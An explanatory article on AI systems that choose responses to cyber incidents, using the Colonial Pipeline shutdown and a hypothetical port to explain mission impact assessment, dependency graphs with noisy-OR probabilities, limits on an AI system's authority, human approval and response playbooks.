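# AI systems that choose responses to cyber incidents: mission impact, limits on authority and human approval

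## What does an AI system for incident response have to decide?

When an intruder gets into a computer network, its defenders must choose what to disconnect, block, switch off or restore, often before they know how far the intruder has got. For years, ordinary software has carried out some of these steps by fixed rules. Researchers and companies now also build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to defend an organisation's own networks, civilian or military. These systems estimate how an attack is affecting the organisation's work, compare possible responses and carry one out. Their task is hard largely because a response can also do harm. For example, if a hospital disconnects its records system to stop an intruder, its doctors lose access to the records.

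The Colonial Pipeline Company moves petrol, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil through 5,500 miles of pipe between the US Gulf Coast and New York Harbor. On 7 May 2021 it found that a criminal group called DarkSide had attacked its office network with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The next day the Associated Press reported that the company had halted all pipeline operations to deal with the threat (Suderman and Tucker, 2021, *Major US pipeline halts operations after ransomware attack*).

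Colonial's chief executive gave Congress the timeline a month later, in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). An employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered work to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that the whole pipeline was down. They wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the separate network that runs the pipeline, if it had not already done so. Nobody in the company yet knew where the attack had started or how far it reached.

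In their advisory that month, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said they had no indication that the ransomware had directly affected the control networks. They noted that Colonial had disconnected certain control systems as a safety measure. The fuel therefore stopped because of the company's own decision. In the hearing record *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), Senator Rob Portman called the disconnection an appropriate response but said it made the pipelines unusable. Colonial supplied about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and many service stations ran out. The shutdown had taken fifteen minutes, but Colonial did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, more than five days later.

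Accounts of the company's motive differ. According to Mediaite's *Colonial Pipeline Shut Down Distribution Because It Couldn’t Bill Customers* (2021), CNN reported that Colonial halted operations because its billing system was compromised and it feared it could not work out what customers owed. The company replied that it had taken systems offline to contain the threat. If CNN's sources were right, the pipeline could not run without its billing system, even though that system moves no fuel, and anyone weighing the response would have needed to know that. Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision", but no one can test this because no one knows what the malware would have done had the pipeline kept running.

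### The basic terms

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. Breaches of security policy also count. The guide is the current one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it takes the definition from federal law. Lawful authority matters because an administrator may routinely make the same file changes that would be an incident if an intruder made them.

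An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches its systems and handles incidents. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research company MITRE, lists knowing what the SOC is protecting and why as the first strategy, since the SOC exists to support the organisation's mission. The mission is the work the organisation must do, such as moving fuel, unloading ships or treating patients.

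Mission assurance means keeping that work going despite attacks and failures. NIST's glossary entry *mission assurance*, which comes from a US Defense Department directive, covers staff, facilities and supply chains as well as networks. The US Air Force's *AFI10-2400* (2026) applies the term more narrowly, to assets the military has designated as critical, so somebody must list those assets before an attack. Mission impact is the change in how well an organisation can expect to do its mission, whether caused by an attack or a response. At Colonial, the response interrupted fuel deliveries.

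A response action is any step that changes a system during an incident, such as blocking a connection, isolating a machine or disabling an account. Containment means response actions that stop an attack from spreading, and false containment is containment applied to a legitimate user, machine or service. A playbook is a sequence of response actions that people have written and approved in advance. Some playbooks are for people to follow, such as CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which set out procedures for US civilian agencies, and others are for software to execute.

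### The decision, step by step

Suppose the SOC of a port operator sees files being renamed in bulk on application server A, which supports crane scheduling. This may be ransomware, which commonly renames files as it encrypts them, or an approved data migration, in which administrators rename files as they move them to a new system. If it is ransomware, the port loses more files while the SOC waits, and the attack may reach other servers, but if it is a migration, disconnecting server A may idle the cranes unnecessarily.

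The system first has to gather evidence about what is happening. CISA tells agencies to check a suspected incident against authorised activity, and gives the example of an administrator using remote tools to install updates. At the port, this means looking for a change record that covers server A tonight, finding out which account started the renaming, and testing whether the renamed files still open. It also means checking other servers, because Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search leads responders to underestimate an incident, which can then continue elsewhere unnoticed. A change record alone would not rule out an attack, because an attacker could be active on the same night as the migration.

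The system must next estimate the attack's impact on the mission. Musman, Temin and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions*, considered this virtually impossible with the methods of their time. They listed what a responder would want to know: which parts of the mission the attack affects, whether the organisation can carry on, whether it should wait for recovery, and whether it can save part of the mission. For the port, much depends on whether the cranes can work for some hours from a schedule already printed or stored elsewhere. Musman and colleagues believed that better answers would lead to more targeted responses. The Colonial case suggests why, since people who do not know the scope of an attack tend to choose the response that covers every possibility, which is usually the most disruptive one.

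The system must then list the responses open to it, including leaving server A alone while someone telephones the administrators, because waiting also has consequences. Four possible responses show how much the outcome depends on which of the two explanations is correct.

| Response at the port | If it is ransomware | If it is an approved migration |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and check with the administrators | Encryption goes on during the check | No harm |
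| Disable the account doing the renaming | May stop the attack, unless the attacker holds other accounts | The migration halts partway |
| Block server A from shared file storage | Protects the shared files but not those on server A | The migration fails, and scheduling may fail if it needs that storage |
| Isolate server A from the network | Stops the attack spreading from server A, though encryption there may continue | Crane scheduling loses server A until someone reconnects it |

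CISA asks defenders to compare candidate responses by considering any further harm to mission operations and services, how long containment will take, how complete it will be, and how it will affect evidence. These considerations can conflict. Switching server A off would stop the encryption at once but would also wipe the server's working memory, where investigators might have found traces of the intruder. How long a response stays in place also matters. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours from a temporary one that can stay for two weeks. A port might tolerate the isolation of server A for an hour between ships, but not for a day.

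An AI system needs authority to carry out the response it prefers. Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. MITRE recommends a written charter for the SOC, signed by executives. At Colonial, according to Blount, anyone in the company could order work to stop if they believed the safety of its systems was at risk. An AI system needs its own written grant of authority that states which actions it may take, on which assets, when and under what conditions. A policy gate, which is rule-based software outside the AI model, can compare each proposed action with the grant and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

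Some actions will need that person's approval. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for AI agents in a SOC, the system may take reversible containment measures after a second agent has checked the evidence, but it needs a human operator's approval for irreversible changes to the network. This distinction is sensible, but a reversible action can have irreversible effects. An engineer can reconnect server A in a minute, but the hours a ship spent at the quay are lost. Colonial's shutdown was reversible in the same limited sense. Approval also takes time. Over 100 trial runs of *SENTINEL-RL*, the algorithmic part of the decision took a median of less than a tenth of a second, so waiting for a human could easily become the longest step.

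The system then has to act in the right order. If it intends to keep a copy of server A's memory, it must make the copy before it switches anything off. Afterwards it must check that the renaming has stopped and that the port's cranes are still receiving their schedules, because a command that returns "success" doesn't confirm either. CISA treats containment as successful when no new signs of compromise appear. If they do appear, responders return to the analysis and revise the scope of the incident, which may change the estimated impact and, with it, the choice of response.

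Rollback, which comes last, undoes the response action and restores the earlier state. If the administrators confirm the migration, the system should reconnect server A, and someone should check that the half-finished migration has left the files usable. Rollback needs planning before the action. Luczak, in *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*, reported that Colonial's regulator had alleged, in a notice of probable violation, that the company failed to prepare adequately for a manual restart and that this contributed to the national effects of the shutdown. The allegation is not a finding, but it gives a reason to consider how long and how difficult a response would be to undo when comparing it with others.

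### Scripts, recommendations and systems that act

Automation can take over a small part of this sequence or nearly all of it. A fixed script automates only the action, and its writer decides in advance when it should run. The usual product is a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which runs a playbook when a specified event occurs. At the port, a rule might isolate any server on which a program renames more than a set number of files in a minute. Such a rule is fast and predictable, and engineers can read it. But it will also isolate server A during a migration, unless its writer included a check of the change records.

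In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), released jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. Automatic responses have caused such disruption on live networks. The Centre considers these platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team, but it also sees a benefit in automated responses because they can match the speed of attackers who automate their own work.

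An AI system limited to recommendations gathers evidence, estimates impact and compares responses, then recommends one to an analyst, who decides and acts. At the port, it might report that it has found no change record and propose disabling the account before isolating the server. The analyst can call the administrators before acting. This lets a person stop a wrong conclusion from affecting the cranes, if they have the time and information to disagree.

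A system that chooses and acts also carries out its choice, within the authority it has been given. Unlike with a script, people have decided beforehand only what the system may do about server A, not what it will do. How much it may do without asking varies by organisation and by action, so a single system can act alone on a user's laptop but only make recommendations about server A. *SENTINEL-RL* lists five things, not including detection accuracy, that chief information security officers ask about before they authorise any such agent: the cost of false alarms, whether its actions are reversible, how to test containment safely beforehand, compliance with audit rules, and when a human must step in.

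Reinforcement learning, one of two techniques that recur in systems that choose responses, trains software by trial and error. The software observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number calculated by a formula that its designers wrote. Over many simulated attacks, training adjusts the software's policy (the rule that turns what it observes into an action) to raise the total reward over a whole attack. The total matters because isolating a server disrupts work now but may prevent much greater harm later. For the port, designers might subtract points for each encrypted server and for each hour that a crane stands idle. If the formula left out the cranes, training would produce a policy that isolates servers freely. The result also depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real network.

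A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. Other software gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a log search or a command that isolates a machine. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. The agent can read a change record or an administrator's message in ordinary language, which a script cannot do unless someone has written a rule for it. It can also confidently state something false or propose a response action that makes no sense on the network it is defending.

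*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) combines a language model with planning methods from reinforcement learning. The model reads system logs and threat reports and proposes several response actions. The agent then simulates recovery after each one, discards actions that the simulation shows to be hallucinations, and selects the most effective of the rest. If the alerts that follow differ from its predictions, it revises its estimate of the attack and plans again. In tests on logs from real incidents, it produced effective response plans 23 percent faster than leading general-purpose models and earlier methods. The tests used recorded data, so a wrong choice could not interrupt a working service.

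## How can it work out what an incident does to a mission?

An alert about server A identifies the machine and some suspicious activity on it, but not how trouble there would affect the unloading of ships at the port. An AI system has to work that out before it can choose a response. Researchers call this mission impact assessment, and have mostly approached it by building a model of the organisation's work before any attack happens.

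MITRE's method simulates the work over time, with and without the incident, and compares the results. Alexander Motzek and Ralf Möller, with colleagues at the University of Lübeck in Germany, later developed a method that calculates the probability that a failure on one machine will spread and harm the mission.

### Simulating the work

MITRE's method starts with a model of the mission as a timed workflow. Musman and colleagues used Business Process Modeling Notation, a standard way of drawing work as a sequence of tasks and decisions, partly because commercial software can simulate such a drawing. Analysts record how long each task takes and which machines and information it uses. They also choose numerical measures of how well the mission goes, called measures of effectiveness. For the port, one measure might be the number of containers unloaded before a ship has to leave.

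Musman and colleagues included timing because they objected to how the US military labelled systems. Once it called a system mission-critical, it always treated the system as critical, although a system's importance changes during a mission. Server A matters a great deal when a ship has just berthed and hardly at all when the quay is empty.

No analyst could model every technique an attacker might use, so the method covers only an attack's effects on a machine or a piece of information. Musman and colleagues grouped these effects into six classes.

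| Class of effect | What it could mean at the port |
|---|---|
| Degradation | Server A responds slowly |
| Interruption | Server A stops responding |
| Modification | An attacker changes the order in which the cranes unload containers |
| Fabrication | An attacker adds a false customs release |
| Interception | An attacker copies the cargo lists |
| Unauthorised use | An attacker uses server A to attack other machines |

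When an incident occurs, an analyst enters the affected resource, the class of effect and the estimated start and end times, and then runs the simulation again. The analyst needs many runs, because mission results vary even without an incident. The mission impact is the difference between the measures of effectiveness with and without the incident.

Musman and colleagues tried this on a military team that must choose a weapon for a target it can engage only for a short time. At 11:30 the team loses access to data about airborne weapons and doesn't know why. Meanwhile, the network staff see a denial-of-service attack disrupting several routers by flooding them with traffic, but they don't know which missions rely on those routers. The model links the two events because it includes the route that the weapon data takes. The team can proceed with the ground weapons it already knows about, wait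 for the missing data, or give up.

In the simulation, the team could wait ten minutes and then proceed with ground weapons without reducing its chance of success. If the network recovered within twenty minutes, the wider choice of weapons would leave the team better off than if it had acted at once. After that, the delay would hurt the team more than the wider choice helped. So at 11:40 the team needs to ask the network staff whether they can clear the attack in the next ten minutes, a deadline it could not get from a fixed label such as "mission-critical".

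The port could use the same reasoning. If the crane operators have a printed schedule for the next three hours, they can keep unloading for that long without server A. The SOC could then isolate the server with little effect on the mission, provided it can reconnect it before the schedule runs out.

*Approaches to Modeling the Impact of Cyber Attacks on a Mission* (Kott, Lange and Ludwig, 2017) describes a larger simulation on the same principle, which gave some unexpected results. The simulation, AMICA, was a prototype that the US Defense Department funded in 2015. It modelled a military air operations centre, which plans each day's flights in a campaign, along with the attackers and defenders of its network. Halving the speed of certain planning systems had no effect on the mission, because the staff could still keep up. Cutting the centre's external connection reduced completed flight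 plans by a tenth or more only when the outage lasted over three weeks. Attacks on critical machines at random moments were disruptive but not devastating, while well-timed attacks on the same part of the network did severe harm.

Simulation on this scale is slow to set up. Musman and colleagues altered their model by hand for each incident, which they considered unacceptable for live use. They were looking for ways to convert the model into a form that a computer could evaluate faster, and suggested that analysts could also work out a playbook of responses in advance. Some years later, *Mission Models for Cyber-Resilient Military Operations*, by Noel, Dudman and colleagues, still described MITRE's approach as needing manual changes and repeated runs. An AI system that must act within seconds could use stored results from such a model, but only for incidents that someone had already simulated.

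### Following a failure through a dependency graph

In *Probabilistic Mission Impact Assessment based on Widespread Local Events*, Motzek, Möller and colleagues use a dependency graph in which every link has a probability. They built on Jakobson's impact dependency graphs, in which damage to a machine lowers its operational capacity and the loss passes up to the mission. Jakobson had devised special measures to calculate how the loss spreads, but Motzek and colleagues wanted to use ordinary probability theory so that people could check what each number meant.

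Business experts draw the top part, the mission graph. It shows how the organisation depends on its processes, each process on functions, and each function on particular machines or services. The experts include only the machines they know about. A manager can name the web service that customers use but may not know about the database behind it.

The resource graph covers these hidden dependencies between machines. A large network has too many for people to list, so software estimates them from traffic. The software sets the probability that machine X fails when machine Y fails to Y's share of the traffic X receives. For example, if server A receives 80 percent of its traffic from a database server and almost all the rest from shared file storage, its probability of failing is 0.8 when the database fails and about 0.2 when the storage fails.

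Security experts supply the last part, the "shock events". A shock event is anything that could directly stop a machine from working as intended, such as an attack, a hardware fault or a response action. The expert estimates only how likely each event is to impair the machine it hits, and doesn't need to understand the mission because the rest is calculated from the graph.

A function or process often depends on several things, and the model combines them with a rule called noisy-OR. Suppose that n of the things Y depends on have failed, and that each failure would stop Y with probability p₁, p₂ and so on. Y keeps working only if it survives every one of them. It survives the first with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. If these are independent, the probability that Y fails is

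P(Y fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

"OR" means that any one failure can be enough, and "noisy" means that it may not be. Motzek and colleagues use a version in which nothing fails without a cause somewhere in the graph. This keeps the calculation simple, but it also gives any dependency missing from the graph a probability of zero.

### Working through the port example

Suppose server A has failed. The following probabilities are invented, and the small graph resembles the one Motzek and colleagues use to introduce their method.

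| If this fails | this fails or suffers harm | with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | Crane scheduling | 0.9 |
| Server A | Customs release | 0.1 |
| Crane scheduling | Unloading | 0.7 |
| Customs release | Unloading | 0.8 |
| Unloading | The port's mission | 0.9 |

The failure can reach unloading through crane scheduling, with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, or through customs release, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Noisy-OR combines the two:

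P(unloading stops) = 1 − (1 − 0.63)(1 − 0.08) = 0.66

Stopped unloading harms the mission with probability 0.9, so the probability of harm to the mission is 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.59.

Adding 0.63 and 0.08 would give 0.71, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which both functions fail and either failure alone would have stopped unloading. In a larger graph, the total could exceed 1. Double-counting also occurs when routes that share a link are treated as separate. At the port, both routes to the mission pass through unloading, so the link from unloading to the mission would be counted twice. Motzek and colleagues blame errors of this kind for the misleading results of many earlier methods.

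An exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of overlapping routes grows, so the software estimates the answer by random trials. In each trial, it switches every link on or off at random according to its probability, then checks whether an unbroken route leads from the shock event to the mission. The share of trials with such a route is the estimate. *Selection of Pareto-efficient response plans based on financial and operational assessments* (Motzek, Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues, 2017) gives an expected error of at most 0.775 divided by the square root of the number of trials, so 10,000 trials keep it below one percentage point. The calculation takes seconds even for densely connected graphs with hundreds of machines, which is fast enough for many live incidents.

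Motzek and colleagues define an impact as "not operating as fully intended", so the 0.59 covers a short delay as well as a closed port. Their model can be more specific if the business experts attach consequences to a process. Suppose that when unloading stops, there is a 0.3 probability that a ship misses its departure. The probability of a missed departure after server A fails is then 0.66 × 0.3, or about 0.2. That figure is more useful to a port manager than a general probability of harm. MITRE's simulation gives more detail, since it can estimate how many containers stay on the ship.

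### Counting the harm from a response

The calculation doesn't depend on why server A stopped working. If the SOC isolates it, server A can no longer serve the cranes, and the security expert gives the shock event a probability of 1. The rest of the graph is unchanged, so isolation has the same 0.59 probability of harming the mission.

Suppose the evidence gives a 40 percent chance that an attack is under way and will stop server A if nobody responds. The expected harm through server A is then 0.4 × 0.59, or 0.24, and isolating the server would raise it to 0.59. The SOC might still be right to isolate it, since the attack could otherwise spread to machines that matter more, but the system needs to estimate the benefit of protecting those machines separately. Motzek and colleagues do this with a financial calculation, then look for response plans that do reasonably well on both measures.

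Narrower responses produce smaller shocks. When a firewall rule blocks a connection, the model removes that link from the graph and applies the link's probability directly to the machine that was receiving the data. Otherwise it would count the same loss twice. If a blocked port cuts server A off from the shared file storage, server A fails with probability 0.2 and the probability of harm to the mission is about 0.12, roughly a fifth of the figure for isolation.

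The model also repeats the calculation for the short, middle and long term. Motzek and colleagues assume that shutting down a machine makes it unavailable in all three periods. They assume that a restart makes it unavailable in the short term, leaves a 0.6 probability of trouble in the middle term because the hardware may not come back, and has no long-term effect. For a restart of server A, the probabilities of harm to the mission would be 0.59, 0.36 and zero. The periods have no fixed length, and in the basic version each calculation is independent of the one before. The model can therefore show that a restart is better than a shutdown, but it can't produce a deadline like the one in MITRE's targeting example.

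Motzek and colleagues applied the method to an energy distributor whose network includes more than 13,000 energy stations. The software learned the resource graph from several months of traffic in a full replica of the company's systems, and business and IT experts supplied the mission graph in separate interviews. The team then assessed possible responses to an attack that corrupts or leaks a database. Shutting down the file server had a 40.8 percent probability of affecting the company's mission, compared with 7.2 percent for the web server. For patching the file server, the probability was 3.6 percent at first but rose to 37.2 percent in the middle period because a patch may force a restart. Someone comparing only the technical descriptions of these actions could easily miss such differences.

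### Missing and outdated dependencies

A response can do harm through a dependency that nobody has recorded. Javorník, Komárková and Husák (2019), in *Decision Support for Mission-Centric Cyber Defence*, warn that a security team may interrupt a critical service by blocking traffic from an infected system, not knowing that the service relies on that system. If the port's graph lacked the link between server A and crane scheduling, only the customs route would remain. The calculated harm from isolating server A would fall from 0.59 to 0.07, and the system would treat a very disruptive action as fairly safe.

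The opposite error occurs when the graph leaves out a backup. Suppose crane scheduling can run on either server A or a standby machine. Isolating server A alone would then harm the mission only through customs release, with a probability of 0.07, but a noisy-OR model would still give 0.59. A different rule, noisy-AND, handles systems that fail only when all their supports fail. Motzek and colleagues mention it but use noisy-OR throughout their 2017 paper, arguing that it is often "a safer approach". That is reasonable for assessing an attack, where overestimating the harm leads to extra caution. But overestimating the harm from a response may lead the system to leave an infected server connected.

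Graphs also go out of date. *Assessing Mission Impact of Cyberattacks* (Kott, Stoianov and colleagues, 2016), a NATO workshop report, notes that servers go down for maintenance or move from one mission to another. Staff also change how they work during an attack, and are often very good at getting around a broken process. A model that leaves out these adaptations will tend to overestimate the harm.

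Some dependencies end while a mission is still in progress. Noel and colleagues give the example of a trip to Munich airport by bus, underground and suburban train, where a bus breakdown no longer matters once the traveller has reached the underground station. They recommend dividing a mission into smaller stages until each depends on the same things from start to finish. For the port, this might mean separate graphs for berthing, unloading and departure. Dividing the mission this way makes the model more accurate but leaves more graphs to maintain.

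Building and maintaining these models takes a lot of work. According to Kott and colleagues, the AMICA prototype took three person-years to build and had only the features and data needed for demonstrations. A separate dependency graph for a large military organisation took more than seven person-years and needed further work whenever the infrastructure changed. They concluded that detailed simulation might suit governments and large enterprises facing serious threats, but not casual users. A small port operator could probably build and maintain a graph of its few most important services, which would at least cover the decision about server A.

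Learning the graph from traffic would reduce the work of building it, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Kott and colleagues describe an EU-funded project called PANOPTESEC, which tested its software on a replica of an Italian water and energy company's systems. The software looked for direct connections and for pairs of services whose communications rose and fell in similar patterns, a sign that one might depend indirectly on the other. It found many dependencies that the operators had not identified. But a team connected with AMICA found that automated tools missed too many real dependencies and reported too many false ones, so it drew its graph by hand.

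The type of network may explain part of the disagreement. Machines that control an electricity grid tend to exchange the same kinds of message with the same partners, whereas people in a large military organisation use shared machines for many purposes. Motzek and colleagues assume that each device has one main purpose and receives little irrelevant data. In their example, a workstation that downloads five terabytes of cat pictures from a file server would make the server look far more important than it is. At the port, a large copy of security-camera footage sent to server A could reduce the database's share of its incoming traffic from 80 percent to 8 percent. The calculated harm to the mission from losing the database would fall from 0.47 to 0.05, although the cranes would need the database as much as before.

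Traffic volume can be a misleading measure of a server's importance, as one of PANOPTESEC's discoveries shows. The company's control-room screens were sending many requests to one communication server, which normally rejected them, and then using a second server that did the work. The operators had not known this, and corrected the settings when they found out. Software that measured importance only by traffic volume might have rated the first server highly, even though the screens were getting nothing useful from it.

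Language models could also help build these graphs, since they can read architecture documents, change records and support tickets. However, Noel and colleagues point out that documents and experts' memories tend to describe a system as people designed or understood it, rather than as it is after years of fixes. A language model using these documents would repeat their errors. Its suggestions would be more useful if other software compared them with current traffic and a person checked the links to the most important services.

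### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts mostly ask an expert to put a number on the links they cannot derive from traffic. Kott and colleagues call this guessing, and consider it expensive and of doubtful accuracy. Motzek and colleagues reply that people can check a local probability against experience. If an expert says a function fails nine times out of ten when a particular server is unavailable, maintenance records may show whether that is true.

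Some errors in these probabilities matter much more than others. If the probability that crane scheduling fails without server A were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the probability of harm to the port's mission would fall from 0.59 to 0.36. Doubling the customs probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the probability of harm only from 0.59 to 0.62. An organisation can run this test on every link in its graph and use its limited expert time on the few links where an error could change a decision.

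Probabilities based on traffic have a different weakness. Motzek and colleagues admit that treating a share of traffic as a probability of failure seems a "venturesome assumption", though they report good results with it. The shares of all the machines that send data to server A must add up to 1, but several of those machines could each be essential. If server A can't work without a login server that sends it only a few bytes, the rule will give that dependency a probability close to zero. An expert should therefore review small flows from login servers and similar services, even when the rest of the graph looks plausible.

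### Attacks that leave the machines running

Both methods are easiest to apply when something stops working. An attacker may instead change data, which damages its integrity, or copy it, which breaches its confidentiality. If someone alters the customs releases at the port, the cranes will keep unloading at full speed, and the port may hand over a container that customs meant to hold. The NATO workshop's report describes the measurement of integrity and confidentiality in missions as "poorly understood".

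AMICA's simulations show that an attack's effect on a mission can depend heavily on its timing. The simulated attackers changed data in systems that supported flight planning, but only changes made after the day's last consistency check, about halfway through the day, affected the mission. An ordinary dependency graph would have rated any such attack as severe. For attacks after the check, the share of plans with undetected changes ranged from 3 to 100 percent, depending on the attacker's speed and skill. Discovering a breach also delayed some plans by days, because staff had to check their data again.

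MITRE's method can account for these harms. Musman and colleagues proposed marking each piece of information with its integrity and confidentiality, and lowering the measures of effectiveness when an attack violates either. But someone still has to decide how much a false customs release should lower the port's results, and experience with outages doesn't help much with that.

Sun, Singhal and Liu, in *Who Touched my Mission*, use a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, to infer how likely it is that an intrusion has tainted a task or mission. They start from the dependencies between objects inside a computer system, such as files and running programs. At the port, this could help staff identify which schedules to check before using them. Javorník and colleagues set separate confidentiality, integrity and availability requirements for each process, using a system for sharing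 medical images as their example. They also model the different ways an organisation can carry out its mission, so that their software can look for the one an attacker is least likely to disrupt. With separate requirements, the port could give high priority to the accuracy of customs releases even when a few hours' delay would do little harm.

### Testing the models against real incidents

Much of the published testing concerns speed and plausibility. Motzek and colleagues first tested their method on random graphs and found that its running time grows in proportion to the number of links. For the energy distributor, an outside IT specialist judged that the learned graph contained the most important devices and had reasonable dependencies. This is useful evidence about the graph, but it doesn't show that shutting down the file server would disrupt the company's work about 41 percent of the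 time. Kott and colleagues say that the PANOPTESEC models have never been "fully validated". Their judgement carries some weight because one of them, Lange, had helped to develop the method.

Motzek and colleagues argue that a large set of past incidents isn't necessary because, if experts have checked each local probability, the result follows mathematically from those numbers and is therefore sound. This is true only if the graph is complete and the noisy-OR rule fits the organisation. At the port, a resourceful supervisor might keep unloading going if either the scheduling or the customs system failed. The two risks would then not be independent, and the combined figure would be too high even if every probability were correct.

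More recently, Yoon and colleagues extended an earlier mission impact model to cover noisy data and several strategies for attackers and defenders. They had previously tested it only against attackers who chose at random. Testing under these harder conditions can show whether an estimate stays reliable when its inputs are poor, but not whether the model describes a particular organisation correctly.

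Motzek and colleagues lacked a large standard dataset for validation, but an organisation can collect some evidence itself. Each time the port takes server A offline for maintenance, it can record whether crane scheduling failed, whether unloading stopped and how long staff managed without the server. After a year or two, it could compare these records with the 0.9 and 0.7 in its graph. Planned outages will probably make the port look more resilient than it is, because staff can print a schedule beforehand and choose a night with no ship at the quay.

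## How does it list and compare possible responses?

An estimate of mission impact helps only if the system has several responses to compare. If isolation is the only response listed for server A, the system can either isolate the server or do nothing. Even a very accurate estimate won't add the narrower response that would have kept the cranes working.

### Where the options come from

Most organisations start from their playbooks. According to *From Legacy to Standard* (2025), many of these are still free text in PDFs, Word documents, internal wikis and emails. An analyst can follow these, but software can't execute "disconnect the affected systems" until somebody specifies which systems, with which tool and in what order. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found significant gaps in the design and usability of playbooks.

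The standards organisation OASIS publishes CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a playbook format that both people and software can read. OASIS explains that a CACAO playbook consists of steps that run in sequence or in parallel, with conditions such as "if" and "while". Each step has an agent, which carries out the action, and a target, which the action affects. At the port, the agent might be a firewall and the target server A. SOARCA, a program that runs these playbooks, can jump to an exception step when a step fails, according to its documentation (COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*). If the port's firewall rejected a new rule, the exception step could alert the SOC, so that the playbook would not continue as though the connection were closed.

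The current version of the standard, OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, dates from 2023. It requires each playbook to identify its creator, and a playbook can also carry an expiry date and a digital signature. The signature lets the port check who signed a playbook and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it suits the port. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can use them. For example, a playbook from a port with a standby scheduling server might isolate the main one immediately.

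*From Legacy to Standard* proposes using language models to convert old playbooks to the CACAO format. This could save a lot of manual work, but if the model swapped two steps, the converted playbook might isolate a server before anyone had copied its memory. Someone who knows the original procedure should check the result.

Playbooks cover only the incidents their writers foresaw. For other incidents, a system can draw on a catalogue of individual measures, such as MITRE's D3FEND, which groups defensive techniques by purpose, for example isolating systems, evicting intruders or restoring services. D3FEND also links techniques to the things they act on, such as accounts, files and network traffic. If an attacker is using a stolen account, software can look up the techniques that act on accounts. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) uses D3FEND's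 taxonomy to divide incident response into six stages, which helps a system avoid, for example, restoring files while the intruder can still encrypt them. A general catalogue can suggest isolating a server, but it has no information about whether the port's cranes depend on that server.

Analysts can also start from the attacker's goal by drawing an attack–defence tree, with the goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. Next to each step, they add the defences that would stop it and the ways the attacker might respond. For example, an attacker who wants to encrypt every copy of the crane schedule must reach both the copy on server A and the one in shared file storage. Blocking server A's connection to the storage protects the second copy, unless the attacker controls another machine with access. Disabling the stolen account may protect both copies, unless the attacker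 has another account. Drawing the tree can therefore lead analysts to consider using the two defences together, an option that a list of single measures might not include. The tree leaves out any attack the analysts didn't think of.

A language model can propose responses that nobody has catalogued. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on logs from 68,000 incidents, paired with response plans. The model generates several candidate responses, and a separate planning procedure selects the most effective. Limiting the model to actions that the organisation can perform removes some nonsensical proposals. The system of agents in *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works with a fixed set of 33 response capabilities.

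### What each option must carry

"Isolate server A" is only a name. To compare it with anything else, the system needs to know what it would do, what it would disrupt and how to reverse it. The port might record two of its options like this:

| Information | Block one connection | Isolate server A |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The link from server A to shared file storage | All of server A's network links |
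| Preconditions | The renaming is still going on | The SOC has another way to reach the server and reconnect it |
| Expected effect | Stops the attack six times in ten | Stops the attack from spreading |
| Side effects | Scheduling may fail if it needs the stored files | Crane scheduling and customs release lose the server |
| Duration | A minute to apply, then a review after an hour | A minute to apply, then a review before the next ship |
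| Rollback | Delete the firewall rule | Reconnect the server and check that the cranes receive schedules |

The system needs to check preconditions again just before it acts, because the evidence behind a decision can expire. *Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) simulates faults in a chemical plant, where an alert expires after ten minutes unless the condition is reported again. Its software queues each action and rechecks the evidence and preconditions when the action starts. At the port, the migration might have finished while the command to isolate server A was waiting.

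CACAO playbooks carry little information about side effects. A playbook's author may give it an "impact" score from 0 to 100, based on their own estimate of how much running it could affect the organisation. OASIS suggests 1 for a non-invasive investigation and a higher number for changing a firewall or quarantining laptops. One number for a whole playbook can't show that step four stops the cranes, or that it does so only when a ship is at the quay. A system with a dependency graph should calculate the current side effects and treat the author's score as a rough warning.

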